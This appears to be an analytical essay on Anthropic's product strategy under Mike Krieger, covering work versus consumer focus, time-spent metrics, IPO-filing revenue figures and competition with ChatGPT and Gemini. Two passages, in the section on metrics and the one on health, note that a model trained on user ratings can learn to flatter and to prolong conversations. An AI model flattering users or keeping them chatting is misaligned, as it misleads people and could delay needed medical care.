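In September 2024, about three months after Artifacts and Projects launched, Krieger told The Verge's Decoder podcast that he wanted people to know Claude for particular jobs. He also warned that an "anything box", a product that offers to do whatever anyone types, invites every ethical objection at once.

The maker of a tool for reviewing contracts can test it on contracts, and people will judge it by how it handles them. The maker of a general-purpose assistant also has to answer for medical advice, homework and election rumours. A narrower reputation might change what people tried first in the Claude app, but the app still accepted almost any request, and Anthropic had to prepare for the rest. For example, it held back shared artifacts while it built a way to report them.

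In March 2025, The Verge asked Krieger on stage at the HumanX conference whether Anthropic was a company for businesses, consumers or both. He answered that it wanted to help people get work done, whether coding or other office work, and was less focused on entertainment. He still saw a "dramatic underbuilding" in the consumer market, had enjoyed running a service with a billion users, and hoped Claude would reach as many people as possible. But he said the critical path did not run through mass-market adoption "right now", so he was describing what to do first.

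Anthropic would instead keep training the best models it could, sell access to them through the API, and build agents for particular fields. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. Claude Code was the first, and Krieger said it had 100,000 users within a week. He'd had the idea for products like it when he joined, but the models weren't good enough until Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly ready.

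He also said that if an agent for research and analysis needs certain data in the earliest stage of a model's training, the company has to decide to include it months before the product exists. This constraint, which most app makers don't have, makes it hard for a company to wait and see who uses its product before choosing an audience.

Anthropic could still reach consumers through other companies' products. In Krieger's third week, Amazon was looking for a new approach to its voice assistant, Alexa, and he coded a simple prototype that used a Claude model. Amazon had the devices and the audience. The work pushed Anthropic to make about a year's worth of speed improvements in three to six months, and some of them also reached its other customers. Krieger said he would love to power more products like this but had no plans for Anthropic to make its own hardware. The drawback is that Alexa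 users remain Amazon's customers, and few of them will start using the Claude app.

### Lightning, luck and people who build things

Krieger gave a more personal reason on Lenny's Podcast in June 2025, saying that consumer success is too unpredictable to plan around. His own record supports him, since Instagram was an enormous hit and his news app, Artifact, was not. *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next*, the episode's page on Lenny's Newsletter, sums up his experience with Artifact as ten units of input for one of output.

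Krieger proposed to serve people who build things, because developers already liked Claude and it was good at coding and at working as an agent. His advice, in the newsletter's summary, was to "embrace who you are and what you could be rather than who others are". This group is wider than people at work, since it includes people like the maker of Flappy Chicken, who probably didn't build it for an employer.

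The argument that consumer hits depend on luck is a good reason not to stake a company on one. It is a much weaker reason not to take cheap steps such as advertising the app or explaining it better in the store. The argument also applies to work products. Claude Code came out of Labs, and Krieger told Sources that the mission of Labs under him was to "find the next Claude Code", which suggests that such successes are hard to plan. But Anthropic had a better starting position in coding, with strong models and customers who were already paying.

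Krieger gave startups similar advice about surviving next to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He suggested they could know one field deeply (as Harvey does in law), understand a particular group of customers, or invent a way of using AI that a large company can't easily copy. Anthropic was taking the same approach to competing with ChatGPT.

### Time spent and the missing measure

Instagram's main measure of success was time spent, which Krieger thought would be the wrong measure for Claude. In an example from Lenny's Newsletter, Claude helped him make a prototype in 25 minutes that would otherwise have taken six hours. If Claude had been worse and the job had taken an hour, measuring by time spent would have rated it more than twice as successful.

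He was also wary of optimising Claude to be liked. People tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained to win those ratings can learn to flatter, and one trained to bring people back can learn to keep a conversation going after it has answered the question.

At the end of that podcast, the host asked Krieger some questions that Claude had written. In one of them Claude, not Krieger, suggested that depth might matter more than frequency, which sums up Krieger's strategy well.

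Krieger admitted that he had no good replacement for time spent as a metric. The newsletter's answer is "actual value delivered", which is more a goal than a measure. Even the six hours in the prototype example are an estimate of work that nobody did. A company can automatically count the minutes that millions of people spend in an app, but it has to ask them or guess to find out how many hours they saved.

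Anthropic's business model removes part of the temptation to keep users chatting. The company earns its revenue from metered use and subscriptions and has no advertising tier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It therefore loses a little money when a subscriber on a flat fee chats for longer, whereas a company that sells advertisements gains from every extra minute.

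By contrast, when customers pay by the token, a wordy answer or a roundabout agent costs them more and earns Anthropic more. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has resisted this incentive. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Competition gives Anthropic a good reason to resist, because a business, unlike someone scrolling through photos, can compare bills from several AI companies.

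### The case for scale

Krieger conceded that ChatGPT had the advantage in reach, brand and user habit. PYMNTS's *AI's Push for Consumer Scale and Enterprise Infrastructure* reported that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users and called this a distribution advantage. By August 2026 it had more than a billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches technology firms.

A large consumer audience also helps an AI company win users at work. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes at home already knows the tool when they need help with a spreadsheet at work, and may ask their employer to pay for it. More than 60 percent of AI users in the US say they use the tools for work, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. So Anthropic could not avoid competition for work users by leaving entertainment to others.

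Another argument for scale is that consumer AI may have only one winner. If people want a single assistant that knows them, the leader gets harder to displace every month, and a company that waits may never get in. But the same argument can justify staying out, because if ChatGPT had already won by 2024, Anthropic would have spent money chasing it and still finished a distant second.

The market has turned out to be less closed than that. Sacra reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, although a monthly count is easier to reach than ChatGPT's weekly one. Google could put Gemini into its search engine, browser and Android phones. Gemini's success fits what Krieger said in 2024 about built-in assistants, and it suggests that second place in consumer AI was worth having, at least for a company that owned the phone software.

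### Minutes, downloads and reach in 2026

In January 2026, people who used Claude on a given day spent an average of 34.7 minutes in it, the highest figure among the AI apps that the tracking firm Apptopia compared. Claude's lead isn't good evidence of deeper use, because Krieger distrusted time spent as a measure and it would make a bad target.

The number could reflect people working through long tasks, but it could also reflect a small, keen audience. ChatGPT's average includes a great many people who ask one question and leave, and Claude had fewer of them. Minutes will also become a worse measure of how much people use Claude, because an agent that works for two hours while its user is away adds almost nothing to the total.

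By early March 2026, Claude had climbed quickly from 42nd to first in Apple's App Store, after Super Bowl advertisements and a public dispute with the Pentagon. According to Sacra, OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free and Go plans, and the Super Bowl advertisements then promised that Claude would stay ad-free.

Neither event made Claude more useful for work. A Super Bowl ad is one of the most expensive ways to reach a mass audience, and it worked much as Ariel's 2024 advice to promote the app had implied. But the ad's message depended on the earlier choice to put work first. Anthropic could afford to promise no advertising in Claude because most of its revenue came from businesses, while OpenAI had to cover the cost of hundreds of millions of free users.

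App Store rankings mostly reflect recent downloads, so first place doesn't show how many people kept using the app. Forecasts from around June 2026 put Claude far behind in regular use. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4 percent of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30 percent for ChatGPT and 21.8 percent for Gemini. MediaPost printed the same figure for Claude but 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Gemini, without saying how often people had to use them to be counted. In either forecast, ChatGPT's audience is between five and seven times the size of Claude's. Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst, told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". That is too strong for an app that had recently topped the App Store, but it fairly describes the gap in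 weekly use.

### Who pays Anthropic

The best financial evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024, the year Krieger arrived, to $4.6 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure for a year earlier, according to an amended filing of 2 November reported in PPC Land's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic still made an operating loss that quarter, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice and took $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

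Sacra divides the revenue in two ways, neither of which isolates consumer revenue. One is by form of payment, with 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 coming from metered use and 21 percent from subscriptions. But subscriptions include the Team plan, and many people use individual plans for work. Metered use also includes use of the models in other companies' consumer products.

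The other division is by size. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September, and together accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of the total. The remaining 26 percent came from about 40 million smaller customers, who include small firms, freelancers and programmers as well as consumers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, describes the large customers as "organisations and prosumers". Prosumers are individuals who buy professional tools.

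On average, a large customer brought in about $2.2 million over the year, and a smaller one about $230, or $19 a month. The $19 is close to the $20 price of a monthly Pro plan, but probably by chance, because the average mixes people who subscribed briefly with businesses that spent tens of thousands of dollars. Forty million customers is also a lot for a product that was supposed to leave the mass market for later. Most of them are surely individuals, whether or not they use Claude for work.

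Net revenue retention, the closest thing in the prospectus to a measure of depth, compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much. Spending is a better sign of value than minutes of use, because a company that gets nothing for its money has a reason to stop paying. But a business can pay for a lot of wasted work before it notices, and some of the many companies trying out agents will do so.

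Spending is also uneven. Enterprise users who don't write code each cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month, according to Rijo's account of the prospectus. At that rate, a company would need more than 110 such employees to spend $100,000 a year. So most of the large sums probably come from coding and products built on the API. Artifacts and Projects, which Anthropic designed for employees who don't code, may be useful to many people without accounting for much of the growth. This supports Krieger's choice of work over entertainment, but it is weaker evidence that the revenue would come from the Claude app.

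Relying on large customers also carries risks. The top five supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of all revenue passed through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic thus came to depend on cloud companies for its sales, though it had avoided relying on phone makers to reach its audience.

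Selling products for work also puts Anthropic in competition with its own customers, which is not usually a problem for a consumer app. Krieger told The Verge in 2025 that he had called the head of Cursor, a coding tool that ran on Claude models, with a warning about Claude Code. He saw the products as complementary, and some people did use both. Cursor has since built its own model, Composer 2.5, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sacra also cites a Forbes report from November 2026 that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

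### Health, Duet and one Claude

Anthropic began to pursue consumers more directly in 2026. It reportedly had a product lead for consumers, and the push included an offering called Claude Duet. This fits Krieger's remark of the year before, which he had qualified with "right now", but it doesn't show that he had changed his mind, because he was no longer running product. Anthropic also had far more money and people than in 2024, when he had argued that a small product team had to choose between work and the mass market.

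Krieger's own consumer interest was health. He told Sources in May 2026 that it was an open area where Anthropic should do more. He said that with Claude Opus 4.7, using AI to analyse genetic and laboratory data had become "actually useful versus cute". He pointed to Anthropic's January partnership with Function Health, which sells lab tests, as a possible start for Anthropic's own health products.

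Health is an unusual consumer market, and it fits Krieger's earlier reasoning better than entertainment would. Someone with blood test results has a specific task and private documents for Claude to read, and a good answer matters more to them than being entertained. But flattery could also do the most harm in health, because a model that reassures worried people just because they want reassurance could delay a visit to a doctor.

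A search tool for nonprofits briefly rose to the top of Anthropic's list of connectors, the outside services that Claude can use through MCP. Krieger took this as an early sign of how consumer AI products would become popular. If he is right, a small developer could find an audience inside Claude without building an app. But one brief surge is weak evidence, and an audience inside Claude is only valuable if many people use Claude.

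Krieger wanted to bring together three separate products that existed partly because Anthropic had built for particular jobs. Before starting a task, users had to know whether it belonged in the Claude app, Cowork or Claude Code. That is a small nuisance for a programmer but a serious one for someone who has just downloaded Claude after seeing an advertisement. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with the chat app, starting with individual Pro and Max plans, so that users can go from a simple question to a long task in the same conversation.
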